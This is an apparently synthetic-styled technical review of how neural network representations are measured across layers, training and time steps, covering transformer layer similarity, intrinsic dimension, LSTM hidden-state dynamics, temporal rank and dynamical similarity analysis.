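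Balcells and colleagues looked for belief geometry in six open language models by giving them prompts of 20,000 symbols from 40 hidden Markov processes on which they had not been trained. At the best layer, probes recovered the beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.83 to 0.99. The geometry was coarser early in the prompt and became finer later. Since the weights were fixed, this improvement came from the growing context and not from training. Inserting a different belief generally moved the models' predictions towards those implied by that belief. However, the belief includes the next-symbol probabilities, and the experiments did not establish whether the rest of the belief affects later predictions.

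Results are weaker for more natural text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write ordinary prose while steering it along one of eight directions, which changed according to a ring-shaped Markov chain. A 110-million-parameter transformer trained on this text represented the correct beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.49. On the same documents, $R^2$ was 0.41 for a control model trained on text in which the steering could jump from any direction to any other. Most of the fit therefore came from recognising the current direction from the text, and only a small part from learning the order of the ring.

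## The layers of a language model as it trains

Nobody can derive the geometry that each layer of a language model should have for ordinary text, so researchers compare the layers with one another and track the differences through training. However, neighbouring layers look alike even in an untrained model, because each layer only adds to the residual stream.

### Why neighbouring layers look alike

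If a layer's addition is at right angles to the running vector and a fifth as long, the vectors before and after the layer have a cosine similarity of 0.98. *Deja Vu* (2023), a paper on making language models run faster, found a similarity close to 1 between the vectors before and after an attention or feed-forward module in Meta's OPT models, because the running vector was much longer than the addition. The first layer was an exception, since its additions were larger.

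Small steps still add up. If each of thirty layers moves the vector by a step of that size in a new direction, the similarity between the first vector and the last is only 0.56.

A measure that allows any linear map makes neighbours look closer still. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, centred the activation matrices of successive layers, scaled each to length 1 and computed

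$$\text{linearity}=1-\min_A\lVert\tilde XA-\tilde Y\rVert_F^2.$$

The score was about 0.99 in the models they tested, but much lower when they predicted only what the layer had added. The score also fell during pretraining, so training made successive layers less linearly related. Near-perfect linearity may not hold for all models. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports a linear fit of about 0.95 for every block of GPT-2, but in Mistral 7B the fit ranges from 0.17 for the first block to 0.93 for the last.

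*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, most layers in the first half tend to erase part of the running vector they add to. Around the middle, the layers switch abruptly to strengthening what is already there. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) likewise found that the additions get smaller in later layers and point increasingly in the same direction as the running vector. In a trained 48-layer model, *Loop-μP* (2026) found that the additions of different layers had little in common unless the layers were close together.

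Other patterns exist before training. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) shows that in a model with random weights, the last-token vectors of different texts move closer together in deeper layers. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) found that the vectors of neighbouring tokens within a text become similar right after the first attention layer, with or without training. Comparisons between layers therefore need the untrained model as a baseline.

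### Two groups of layers in Pythia

In *Training-Driven Representational Geometry Modularization Predicts Brain Alignment in Language Models*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 sentences through 19 checkpoints of Pythia, from step 1 to step 143,000. They described each layer with two measures from *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025). They computed each measure on the token vectors $z_1,\dots,z_L$ of a single sentence, then averaged it over sentences.

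The first, *entropy*, measures how evenly the token vectors spread over different directions. It is the natural logarithm of RankMe, computed from the tokens of one sentence and without centring. The second measure, *curvature*, is the average angle by which the path from token to token turns:

$$C=\frac{1}{L-2}\sum_{k=1}^{L-2}\arccos\frac{v_k\cdot v_{k+1}}{\lVert v_k\rVert\,\lVert v_{k+1}\rVert},\qquad v_k=z_{k+1}-z_k.$$

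A straight path has a curvature of 0. Suppose a sentence has four tokens, one at each corner of the square used earlier. Its entropy is 0.69 whatever order the tokens come in. Its curvature is 90 degrees if the path follows the edges, but 135 degrees if it crosses the square first, in the order (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1).

In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, the layers had similar entropy and curvature early in training. Clear bands appeared after about step 4,000, or 8 billion tokens, when the middle and upper layers settled at low entropy and their curvature fell. The interquartile range across layers (the spread of the middle half) grew from 0.31 to 0.81 for entropy and from about 1 to 3 degrees for curvature. Entropy dipped briefly between steps 8 and 64, around the time of the early collapse in effective rank, and fell further after step 1,000, while curvature declined more steadily.

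Liu and colleagues grouped the layers by applying *k-means* clustering to each layer's entropy and curvature at all 19 checkpoints. This method places two centres, assigns each layer to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its layers, then repeats the last two steps. Layers 4 to 15 formed a low-complexity group. Layers 1 to 3, the final layer (16) and the embeddings formed a high-complexity group. The assignments stayed the same when the researchers left out any one checkpoint.

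K-means returns two groups even when layers differ gradually, so this stability does not prove that there are two natural groups. Entropy also probably determined most of the assignments, because it varies over ten times as much between layers as curvature does, and the clustering, as described, does not put the two on a common scale. The growing spread between layers is better evidence of a change during training, since it doesn't depend on the clustering.

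The abnormally large activations at the first token may account for much of the entropy difference. Ten token vectors of equal length at right angles have an entropy of 2.30. If the first becomes 30 times longer and the other nine stay the same, entropy falls to 0.08. Recomputing entropy without the first token would test this explanation. The first token has less effect on curvature because it changes only the first turn, so the decline in curvature suggests that one long vector does not explain the whole change.

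Liu and colleagues report the groups only for the 1-billion-parameter model, so it is unclear whether smaller models form them, or form them at the same point in training. They also tested how well the layers of four model sizes, from 70 million parameters upwards, predicted brain scans of people reading the same sentences. The low-complexity layers predicted the scans better, and the link between low curvature and good prediction was more consistent in larger models.

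### Intrinsic dimension over depth

By another measure, the middle layers are the most complex. *Intrinsic dimension* is the number of coordinates needed to describe a cloud of points locally, even if the cloud is curved. Points on a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1 but an effective rank of 2. The common TwoNN estimator uses the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the points are evenly spread locally in $d$ dimensions, then

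$$P\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1}>m\right)=m^{-d}.$$

The second-nearest neighbour is typically 1.41 times as far away as the nearest in two dimensions, but only 1.04 times as far in 20 dimensions, because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface.

Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, plotted intrinsic dimension against depth for transformers trained on proteins and images. In the protein models, the dimension rose to between 20 and 32 in the first third of the layers, fell to between 5 and 7 for a long stretch and rose again near the output. The curve was flat before training. During training, the early peak formed first and the middle layers compressed later. Protein families were easiest to recognise from nearest neighbours in the compressed layers, so Valeriani and colleagues concluded that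 meaning is represented in the layers after the peak.

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, also found a peak in intrinsic dimension across the layers of five language models with about 7 billion parameters. In four of them, the peak began around layer 6 or 7 of 32 and had mostly ended by layer 20. Untrained models had no peak, and shuffling the words of the input greatly reduced the peak in trained models. In Pythia, intrinsic dimension grew in every layer as training went on.

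Cheng and colleagues located meaning inside the peak, where probes for grammar and word sense approached their best accuracy. Differences in method may explain the disagreement. Valeriani and colleagues averaged activations over all tokens and looked at nearest neighbours, while Cheng and colleagues used the last token and trained probes. A probe can find information that has little effect on which points are closest.

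*Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) also finds that intrinsic dimension peaks in the middle layers of every language model it tests, with a second peak in the late layers of OLMo, Pythia and Qwen. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports that Pythia models of different sizes follow a similar course during training. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a peak of about 19 to 22 dimensions in six smaller models, whose layers are 768 to 2,048 neurons wide.

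High intrinsic dimension and low entropy can occur in the same layers because they describe different sets of points. Liu and colleagues measured how the tokens of one sentence spread, while Cheng and colleagues measured how the last tokens of thousands of texts spread locally. A layer could pull the tokens of each sentence together and still arrange different texts along many dimensions. "Low complexity" therefore refers to two particular measures and does not mean that these layers represent less.

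### Which layers are most reusable

If middle layers hold the most general information, their activations should work best for tasks the model was not trained on. Skean and colleagues tested this on 32 text tasks, including classification and clustering. On nearly all of them, an intermediate layer did better than the last layer, with average gains of 2 to 16 percent, and the best layer was often near the middle.

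Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, found a much smaller advantage for the middle of the residual stream. They trained linear probes on nine language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and averaged accuracy over 24 classification tasks. Probes on the residual stream at 60 percent of the depth scored between 1.1 percentage points below and 1.3 points above probes on the last layer's residual stream. Probes on the input to the feed-forward network at the same depth, which is the residual stream after a normalisation step rescales it, scored 2.0 to 3.5 points above those last-layer probes.

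Middle layers thus seem somewhat more reusable in language models, but much of the benefit depends on where in the layer a researcher takes the activations. Part of the gap between the two studies may come from their tasks, because clustering uses the distances between vectors as they are, whereas a probe can learn to ignore directions that distort those distances.

The rule does not hold for every kind of model. In the image models that Odonnat and colleagues tested, the best place was most often inside the last layer's feed-forward network. *LAYERSCOPE* (2026) finds no universal best depth in video and multimodal models. On one set of video tasks, two models did best at their first video layer and another did best at its last.

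### Stimulus and context in the same layers

These measures summarise a whole layer, but a layer may represent several variables that change differently with depth. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) separated two such variables. Their task has four made-up words, such as "baf" and "zir", each with a correct response, left or right. A hidden context determines the correct responses, and all four reverse when it switches without warning. A model that infers the switch from one error can answer correctly for words it has not yet seen in the new context.

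Zeng and Wang tested 11 Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on this task. They counted a session as showing inference if the model's accuracy on the first new word after the error was significantly above chance. They used the activations to compute two scores for how each model represented the context.

The *generalisation score* tests whether a rule for reading the context carries over to new words. A linear classifier learns to distinguish the two contexts using one pair of words and then has to distinguish them using the other pair. Guessing gives 0.5. The *parallelism score* tests whether switching context moves every word's activations in the same direction. If $v_i$ is the difference between word $i$'s mean activations in the two contexts, the score for $m$ words is the average cosine similarity between these differences:

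$$\text{PS}=\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{v_i\cdot v_j}{\lVert v_i\rVert\,\lVert v_j\rVert}.$$

In versions of the analysis where conditions have no fixed partners, Zeng and Wang try every pairing and keep the highest average.

Suppose a context switch moves one word from (0, 0) to (0, 1) and another from (3, 0) to (3, 1). The parallelism score is 1, and a classifier trained to separate the contexts using the first word also works on the second. If the second word moves from (3, 0) to (4, 0) instead, the score is 0 and that classifier fails on the second word. A classifier trained on both words can still separate the contexts, so ordinary decoding accuracy would not reveal the difference.

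Exchanging the roles of word and context gives the same scores for the word's identity, which Zeng and Wang call the stimulus. These are the results in sessions that showed inference:

| Part of the network | Stimulus generalisation | Stimulus parallelism | Context generalisation | Context parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower third | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| Middle third | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
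| Upper third | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

The context scores come from just before the word appears, and the stimulus scores come from just after. Context scores taken after the word appears are 0.92 and 0.53 in the upper third.

One variable's geometry can thus stay almost constant from layer to layer while another's changes greatly. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, give a smaller example. They measured how far and in what direction a word's activations moved when the word had a new phrase around it. In four models, concrete words moved slightly less than abstract ones a quarter of the way through the network, but slightly more three quarters of the way through. At both depths, concrete words moved in more consistent directions.

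The stimulus's stability is unsurprising in Zeng and Wang's task, because the word is the last thing the model has read. An untrained network would probably preserve it too. The context is more interesting, since the model has to work it out from earlier answers. The context also became more regular with depth in sessions without inference, but its scores there were lower, at 0.85 and 0.56 in the upper third. Model size may explain some of this difference, because larger models showed inference more often.

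Further training changed the same part of the network. When Zeng and Wang fine-tuned the models on examples of the task, the share of sessions with inference rose from 16 to 76 percent, and decoding accuracy for context improved in the middle and upper layers but not in the lower ones. In a second experiment, they trained the models only to make the directions parallel, with no loss for predicting text, and the share rose to 43 percent. This training raised accuracy on the first new word by 21 percentage points when applied to the upper layers, and by 5 points, which was not significant, when applied to the lower layers. The second experiment is better evidence than a correlation that the geometry matters. However, its training used the true context labels, so the models may have improved by learning to identify the context, whether or not the directions became parallel.

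The link between context geometry and model size is mostly weak. After the word appeared, decoding accuracy for context rose significantly with size, but the trends for generalisation (a rank correlation of 0.49, p = 0.12) and parallelism (0.40, p = 0.23) were not significant. Before the word appeared, only parallelism rose significantly with size (0.66, p = 0.03), while decoding accuracy and generalisation each had a correlation of 0.35 (p = 0.30). With only 11 models, these results cannot rule out a moderate effect of size. Inference increased much more clearly with size, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

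## LSTM hidden states from one time step to the next

A trained recurrent network applies the same weights at every time step, so only its hidden state changes as it reads. Besides finding that lower LSTM layers settle first in training, Morcos and colleagues compared the hidden states of trained LSTMs across time steps. They found little similarity even with CCA, and concluded that the state varies nonlinearly. The low similarity is probably real, but a purely linear network would also show it if it kept receiving new words.

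### Two networks without inputs

Morcos and colleagues began with a recurrent network whose weights only rotate the hidden state. They ran it 1,000 times from random starting states, with no input, and compared the states at each time step with those at the final step. The states changed greatly when measured by cosine or Euclidean distance, but all the time steps were equivalent when measured by CCA.

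Suppose a two-dimensional state rotates by 30 degrees per step. Its cosine similarity to the final state is 0 three steps before the end, −1 six steps before and 1 twelve steps before. The CCA similarity is 1 at every step, because an invertible matrix always maps the states at that step to the final states.

The second network adds a nonlinear term to the rotation:

$$h_{t+1}=W_{\text{rot}}h_t+\alpha\,\sigma(W_{\text{rand}}h_t)+b$$

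Here $W_{\text{rot}}$ is a random rotation, $W_{\text{rand}}$ is a matrix of random numbers, and $\sigma$ maps each entry to a value between 0 and 1. The time steps were still similar under CCA with $\alpha$ as high as 100. Morcos and colleagues take this value to mean that the nonlinear part is 100 times as large as the linear part.

That ratio can hold only at the start. If the first state has entries of about 1, the nonlinear term adds entries of up to 100. The next step rotates this much larger state without changing its length and adds a new nonlinear term of about the same size as before. From then on, the rotated state and the nonlinear term are roughly comparable in size, so the experiment tests CCA's tolerance for nonlinearity less severely than it would if the ratio stayed at 100.

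### Twenty steps of a trained LSTM

Morcos and colleagues then studied LSTMs trained on the Penn Treebank and WikiText-2. They divided the text into runs of 20 tokens and grouped the hidden states by position within the run. The first activation matrix holds the states at tokens 0, 20, 40 and so on, the second those at tokens 1, 21, 41 and so on. They compared each matrix with the final one, which pairs each state with the state at the end of the same run.

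CCA found little similarity between hidden states until the positions were close to the last one. A shortage of inputs cannot explain this, because it would raise CCA scores. But the paired states follow different words, which could explain it. A language model uses its hidden state to predict the next word, which depends heavily on the latest one, so the state after "the" should differ from the state after "of".

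A linear network with fresh inputs shows the same pattern. Suppose each neuron follows

$$h_{t+1}=0.8\,h_t+0.6\,\varepsilon_{t+1},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a new random input with variance 1. States $k$ steps apart then have a correlation of $0.8^k$, which is 0.80 for neighbours, 0.33 at five steps and 0.01 at 19 steps. Similarity to the final step stays low and then climbs, although the update is linear and the state never settles.

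The comparison therefore does not establish nonlinearity. The late rise also does not show that the state is approaching a final form, since position 19 may fall in the middle of a sentence. If the comparison were repeated with position 10 as the reference and similarity peaked around there, closeness in time would explain the rise.

### Repeating the same input

Morcos and colleagues fed the LSTM the same input for 20 steps to separate the effect of new words from that of the recurrent update. They started the repetition at different points in the text, such as after 1 percent or 10 percent. When it started early, the states at different steps were highly similar by CCA, but still not by cosine or Euclidean distance. When it started after many distinct inputs, the CCA distance increased markedly.

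They infer that the recurrent update is approximately linear at first, and that its nonlinearity depends on the network's inputs so far. The early result is good evidence that new words cause much of the dissimilarity in ordinary text. The late result is harder to interpret. The weights are the same in both cases, so only the states that the update acts on differ. Any smooth function looks nearly linear over a small enough region, so if a few distinct inputs leave the states close together, the update will look linear across them, even though it would look curved over a wider range of states.

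The number of distinct histories could also affect CCA. If an early starting point leaves few of them, the activation matrices have few independent rows, and CCA is high whatever the network does. Shuffling the rows separately for each starting point would measure this effect.

An earlier experiment also casts doubt on a long-lasting effect of history. In *A recurrent neural network without chaos*, Laurent and von Brecht (2016) trained an LSTM with 228 hidden units on the Penn Treebank, then fed it the same real text from two very different starting states. The trajectories converged after about 70 words. If the effect of the starting state fades as quickly in the LSTMs of Morcos and colleagues, starting repetition after 1,000 words or 10,000 should make little difference. The evidence is limited because the published plot follows one neuron in one pair of runs, but it makes the choice of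 states a more likely explanation than long memory.

Without inputs, however, two states of the same LSTM that differed by at most one ten-millionth in each entry eventually followed unrelated paths, a sensitivity known as *chaos*. A repeated word, like no input, brings no new information to pull the paths together, so chaos could also make the states nonlinearly related.

Some trained networks are not chaotic. *How Chaotic Are Recurrent Neural Networks?* (2020) found that the states of an LSTM without input all moved towards a single point. The amount of training may explain why the results differ. *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (2026) describes a test that removes a trained LSTM's input, slightly disturbs its hidden state and measures whether the disturbance grows. An overtrained LSTM was mostly chaotic, with brief windows of order.

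### One stable variable in a changing state

An average over all directions can also miss a small part of the state that stays the same. If one direction in a 650-neuron layer were perfectly stable and the other 649 had no correlation, average CCA would be 0.0015.

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, looked for one such variable in an LSTM language model with two layers of 650 neurons. They chose sentences with five words between subject and verb, including a noun of the opposite number, as in "The *key* to the old *cabinets* still *turns*". For each time step from subject to verb, they trained a linear classifier to predict from the memory cell whether the verb should be singular or plural. They then tested each classifier at all the other steps.

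In sentences that the model handled correctly, classifiers trained at the steps between the subject and the verb lost little accuracy when applied to one another's activations, but those trained at the subject or the verb transferred poorly. The model seems to encode number one way at the subject and in another, more lasting way between the subject and the verb. Giulianelli and colleagues also used such classifiers to alter the LSTM's activations as it processed a sentence. This greatly improved its choice of verb, which is evidence that the model uses the number information the classifiers detect.

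Change in the rest of the state can also be useful. Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025), in *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*, trained a recurrent network to use one kind of evidence and ignore another, depending on context. Over time, the network compressed the differences between inputs that differed only in the irrelevant evidence. This compression would appear as instability in a similarity score, although it is how the network solves the task.

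They also prove that if $m$ numbers can specify each possible input sequence, the hidden states lie on a surface with at most $m+1$ dimensions, where the extra dimension is time. The theorem assumes that the network changes continuously and always starts from the same state. It is of little use for ordinary text, which no small set of numbers can specify.

A measure from *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds* (Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino, 2026) could help test the claim of nonlinear change. It compares distances along a curved surface, so a flat sheet and the same sheet rolled up count as identical. If this measure gave a high score where CCA gave a low one, the states would have bent into a new shape while keeping their earlier arrangement. The measure would need some adaptation for text because it requires inputs that vary smoothly.

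### Temporal rank

A hidden state has a fixed size, which limits how many past inputs it can keep apart. Dobson and Ragni (2026), in *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks*, measure this capacity with the matrix

$$J_t=\left[\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_1}\;\;\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_2}\;\cdots\;\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}\right].$$

Each block describes how the current state would move if one past input changed slightly. The rank of $J_t$ is the number of independent directions in which past inputs can move the state. It cannot exceed $d$, the number of neurons, because $J_t$ has $d$ rows. This bound is all that Dobson and Ragni prove about saturation. It holds for any weights and nonlinearity, but it does not explain why the rank in networks is far below $d$.

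To measure the shortfall, they use the *stable rank*, which gives little weight to directions with a weak effect:

$$\text{srank}(J_t)=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2},$$

where $\sigma_1\geq\sigma_2\geq\dots$ are the singular values of $J_t$. Suppose every input moves the state in its own direction, at right angles to all the others, and its effect shrinks by a factor of 0.8 per step. The stable rank is then $1+0.64+0.41+\dots$, which never exceeds 2.8, however many neurons the network has. Overlap also limits it. Two inputs that move the state in the same direction count as one, even if neither effect has faded.

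Dobson and Ragni ran untrained networks with 200 neurons for 100 steps. In an ordinary recurrent network, the stable rank levelled off almost immediately, far below 200. In an *orthogonal* network, whose recurrent weights preserve the length of the state, it rose for longer but also levelled off well below 200. Keeping signals from fading is therefore not enough to bring the stable rank close to 200, because their directions can still overlap.

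They then built a *shift* network that reserves eight neurons for each time step. Each new input enters the first block of eight, and all earlier blocks move down one place. With random inputs, its stable rank grew steadily throughout the sequence. They compared the three designs, each with eight neurons per time step of the sequence, on two standard memory tests. In the copy task, the network reads ten symbols, waits 100 or 250 steps and reproduces them. In the adding problem, it reads 100 or 250 numbers, two of which are marked, and outputs the sum of those two.

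| Network | Nonlinearity | Copy task | Adding problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ELU | Training diverges | Training diverges |
| Orthogonal | ELU | Nearly solves the shorter version, then returns to guessing | No better than a constant answer |
| Shift | ELU | Solves both lengths | Solves both lengths |
| Shift | tanh | Slowly becomes better than guessing | No better than a constant answer |

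The first three rows support the idea that a network needs high temporal rank to remember over long intervals. The last row is evidence that high rank alone doesn't explain memory, since the shift network had a higher stable rank with tanh than with any other nonlinearity tested, including ELU. The shift network also has advantages besides rank, because it stores every input in a known place and its recurrent weights need no training.

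These results fit the low similarity between distant LSTM states, because a state that responds mainly to a few recent inputs will have little in common with one from 19 words earlier. But Dobson and Ragni did not test LSTMs, and they do not establish how gates affect temporal rank.

A similar limit applies to language models with *linear attention*, which store the past in a matrix of fixed size. *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs* (2026) proves for two common designs that a $d$-by-$d$ matrix that starts empty has a rank of at most $t$ after $t$ tokens, and never more than $d$. According to *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026), pretrained models use far fewer dimensions than the matrix has.

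### When a hidden state settles

None of these measurements determines whether a hidden state eventually stops moving. Chang (2026), in *Backward Coherence and Hidden-State Stability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, gives sufficient conditions, starting from a network that computes a running average:

$$h_t=\left(1-\tfrac1t\right)h_{t-1}+\tfrac1t\,x_t.$$

If the inputs are independent draws from one distribution with a finite mean, $h_t$ converges to that mean. The sequence is a *reverse martingale*, meaning that the expected current state, given the next state, equals the next state, or $\mathbb E[h_t\mid h_{t+1}]=h_{t+1}$. With a constant weight such as 0.2 instead of $1/t$, the sequence is no longer a reverse martingale. Each new input moves the state a fifth of the way toward that input, so the state keeps fluctuating as long as the inputs vary.

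Chang's main theorem covers networks that are only approximately reverse martingales. It makes four assumptions:

- For any given input, the update brings every two states closer together by at least a fixed factor $\rho<1$.
- The inputs have a finite average size.
- The next state contains all the information that later states hold about the expected current state.
- A second network learns to estimate the expected current state from the next one, and the average gaps between its estimates and the true expected states add up to a finite total over an infinite sequence.

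These assumptions guarantee only that the average size of the state stays bounded. Convergence requires a further condition, that the total departure from the reverse-martingale property is finite:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb E\,\big\lVert\mathbb E[h_t\mid h_{t+1}]-h_{t+1}\big\rVert<\infty.$$

This requirement is strict for a network with fixed weights. If the input statistics stay the same and the states have reached their long-run distribution, the average departure is the same at every step, so the sum is infinite unless every term is zero. If every term is zero, the states form an exact reverse martingale, which must be constant under these conditions, so the state no longer responds to its inputs. A trained network that reads varied text indefinitely is therefore closer to the example with a constant weight than to the running average.

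The hidden states in Chang's simulations show no sign of settling either. The total error in predicting each state from the next was 9.2 over 50 steps, 18.5 over 100 and 34.1 over 200, even in networks trained to reduce it. This error differs from the sum in the theorem, but it would almost stop growing if the states stopped changing.

Hidden states lose their dependence on the starting state much more easily than they settle. When Chang ran a network with $\rho=0.9$ from two different states on the same inputs, the gap between the two trajectories shrank to 2 percent of its first-step value within seven steps. Both trajectories can still move as new inputs arrive, as trajectories did in Laurent and von Brecht's LSTM.

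The theorem probably does not apply to LSTM language models. Chang points out that the first assumption fails when a forget gate, which sets how much of a memory cell to keep, reaches 1, and that this is common in tasks with long-range dependencies. Keeping the gates below 1 is not enough. Laurent and von Brecht give weights that make a two-neuron LSTM chaotic even though, with those weights, its forget gates can never exceed 0.9997. Chang's formula for the contraction leaves out the memory cell's influence on the next step's gates, and that influence can drive nearby states apart.

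Chang also proposes a practical rule that treats a state as stable the first time it moves by no more than a chosen distance. On hourly records from 8,000 intensive-care patients, an ordinary recurrent network first met the rule after 34.7 hours on average. A network trained with an added penalty on the error in predicting each state from the next met it after 21.6 hours and predicted deaths about equally well. But one small step does not prove that later steps will be small. The records repeat the last measurement when a new one is missing, so a state may meet the rule only because an hour had little new data. On motion-sensor recordings of people walking, sitting and doing other activities, the penalty made almost no difference. Networks met the rule after 66.3 steps with it and 68.0 without it.

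## Recurrent networks learning combined tasks: comparing the update rule

Training changes the rule a recurrent network uses to update its hidden state, so comparing update rules may be a better way to find out what the network has learned than comparing hidden states.

Suppose one network rotates a two-dimensional hidden state by 30 degrees per step and another rotates it by 60 degrees. Both states travel around the same circle. If the networks start from the same set of points, their states after any number of steps have a Procrustes distance of 0 and a CKA of 1, because one set is a rotation of the other. Yet a state takes 12 steps to return to its starting point in the first network and 6 in the second.

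The update matrices $R_{30}$ and $R_{60}$ reveal the difference. Since the two networks may use different coordinates, a fair comparison should allow for a rotation or reflection $C$. In the new coordinates, the matrix $R_{60}$ becomes $CR_{60}C^{-1}$, which converts a state to the old coordinates, updates it and converts it back. Rotating the coordinates leaves $R_{60}$ as it was, and reflecting them only reverses its direction. The smallest possible distance is therefore

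$$\lVert R_{30}-R_{60}\rVert_F=\sqrt{4-4\cos 30^\circ}\approx 0.73.$$

Measures of shape can sometimes detect differences in timing. If each row of the activation matrix is a time step from a single run instead of a starting point, CKA between the two networks over 12 steps is 0.

### Dynamical similarity analysis

*Beyond Geometry* (Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, 2023) extended this calculation to nonlinear networks. Its method, *dynamical similarity analysis* (DSA), relies on the fact that a nonlinear rule can become linear if we record more quantities. Suppose a system updates $x$ to $0.9x$ and $y$ to $0.5y+x^2$. If we also record $z=x^2$, then $z$ becomes $0.81z$ and $y$ becomes $0.5y+z$, so one 3-by-3 matrix describes the whole update.

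The *Koopman operator* does this for all measurements of a state at once. If $f$ is the update and $u$ is any measurement, the operator turns $u$ into the function that gives its value one step later, $(\mathcal K u)(x)=u(f(x))$. It is always linear, but it usually acts on infinitely many measurements, so researchers have to approximate it.

DSA takes its extra measurements from the past. It joins each state to several earlier ones, a step called *delay embedding*, which can recover information that a single snapshot lacks. Suppose we see only the horizontal coordinate $x_t$ of the point on the circle. One value doesn't reveal which way the point is moving, but two successive values determine the next:

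$$x_{t+1}=2\cos\theta\;x_t-x_{t-1}.$$

The first coefficient is 1.73 for the 30-degree rotation and 1 for the 60-degree rotation.

DSA then reduces the joined states to their $r$ leading directions and rescales these to equal variance. Least squares finds the matrix $A$ that best predicts each reduced vector $v_{t+1}$ from the one before it. With one such matrix for each network, the distance is

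$$v_{t+1}\approx Av_t,\qquad d(A_1,A_2)=\min_C\lVert A_1-CA_2C^{-1}\rVert_F,$$

where $C$ ranges over all rotations and reflections. Some papers report an angle instead, which would be 30 degrees for the two rotations above.

Ostrow and colleagues tested DSA on 240 recurrent networks, including LSTMs, that had learned to remember the latest value, −1 or 1, on each of three channels. Earlier research had found that such networks all solve the task with eight stable *fixed points*, states that the update leaves unchanged, arranged like the corners of a cube. The networks clustered by architecture under Procrustes distance, but the DSA distances between them were all close to zero.

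They also compared three kinds of decision-making network with different update rules but nearly identical average trajectories. DSA distinguished the three almost perfectly, but Procrustes distance did not. Some of this advantage came from the data, because DSA received individual noisy runs while Procrustes distance received only the averages.

DSA can also compare training processes, using one state per epoch instead of one per time step. Ostrow and colleagues did this for small feedforward networks trained with different learning rules. When they counted two closely related rules as one, a classifier based on the DSA distances identified the rule with 89 percent accuracy.

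DSA distances depend on the number of delays and on the rank $r$. For the memory networks, Ostrow and colleagues used 75 delays and a rank of 100. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026), which applies DSA to LSTMs, uses 2 delays and a rank of 3. Distances from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

### A test with noise

In *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs* (2024), Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues compared DSA with CKA and Procrustes distance. They began with trajectories of the Lorenz system, three equations whose solutions settle at a point or move chaotically, depending on the settings. They added different noise samples to two copies of the same trajectory, then halved the noise level twice. Since the underlying motion was identical, an ideal measure would give the same score at all three noise levels. The DSA score changed by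 0.017, the Procrustes score by 0.039 and the CKA score by 0.045.

In a second test, one of the two copies also contained a different trajectory that gradually faded out, so dissimilarity should fall steadily. A straight line fitted the decline with an $R^2$ of 0.99 for DSA, 0.97 for Procrustes distance and 0.96 for CKA.

Guilhot and colleagues call this a very slight advantage, but even that may overstate it. They had chosen DSA's delays by how well it performed on these attractor tests, while the other two measures had no such settings to tune. DSA scores were also the furthest from zero when the underlying motion was the same, and a measure with a large constant error would pass the first test too.

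### Learning a combined task

The main experiment builds on a finding by Driscoll and colleagues that recurrent networks solve a combined task by reusing the dynamics of its component tasks. Guilhot and colleagues used three component tasks in which a network receives two noisy signals. The tasks are to choose the signal with the higher average, to choose the one with the lower average, and to choose the higher one after a delay. The combined task is to choose the lower one after a delay.

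The reference networks were trained only on the combined task, with no weights frozen. Other networks first learned some or all of the component tasks and then the combined one. In most of these, only the input weights could change in the second stage, so the recurrent weights stayed fixed after pretraining. In another group, only the input weights were trained, without pretraining, and a final group was not trained at all. Each group had 72 networks with different settings, and every comparison paired two networks with the same settings.

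If DSA measures what it should, networks pretrained on all the components should be closest to the reference, partly pretrained ones further away and untrained ones furthest. DSA gave this order. The table shows the p-values for whether each group's distance from the reference differed from that of the fully pretrained networks with frozen recurrent weights:

| Group | DSA | CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|
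| Untrained | below 0.001 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Input weights only, no pretraining | below 0.001 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Some components, then frozen | 0.016 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| All components, never frozen | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

The theory makes no prediction about the order of the two fully pretrained groups, so the last row does not count against it. The evidence for a difference between full and partial pretraining is weaker than the evidence for the other results. When Guilhot and colleagues split the networks by architecture, the difference was barely significant in gated networks (p = 0.046) and not significant in plain recurrent ones (p = 0.22).

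They also tracked the distances over six stretches of training. As the reference networks learned the combined task, they became more similar to the networks pretrained on all its components and less similar to the networks in which only the input weights were trained. The reference and input-weight networks had started out alike, when neither group could do the task. Pretraining on two components brought networks no closer to the reference than pretraining on one. CKA and Procrustes distance did not show these changes.

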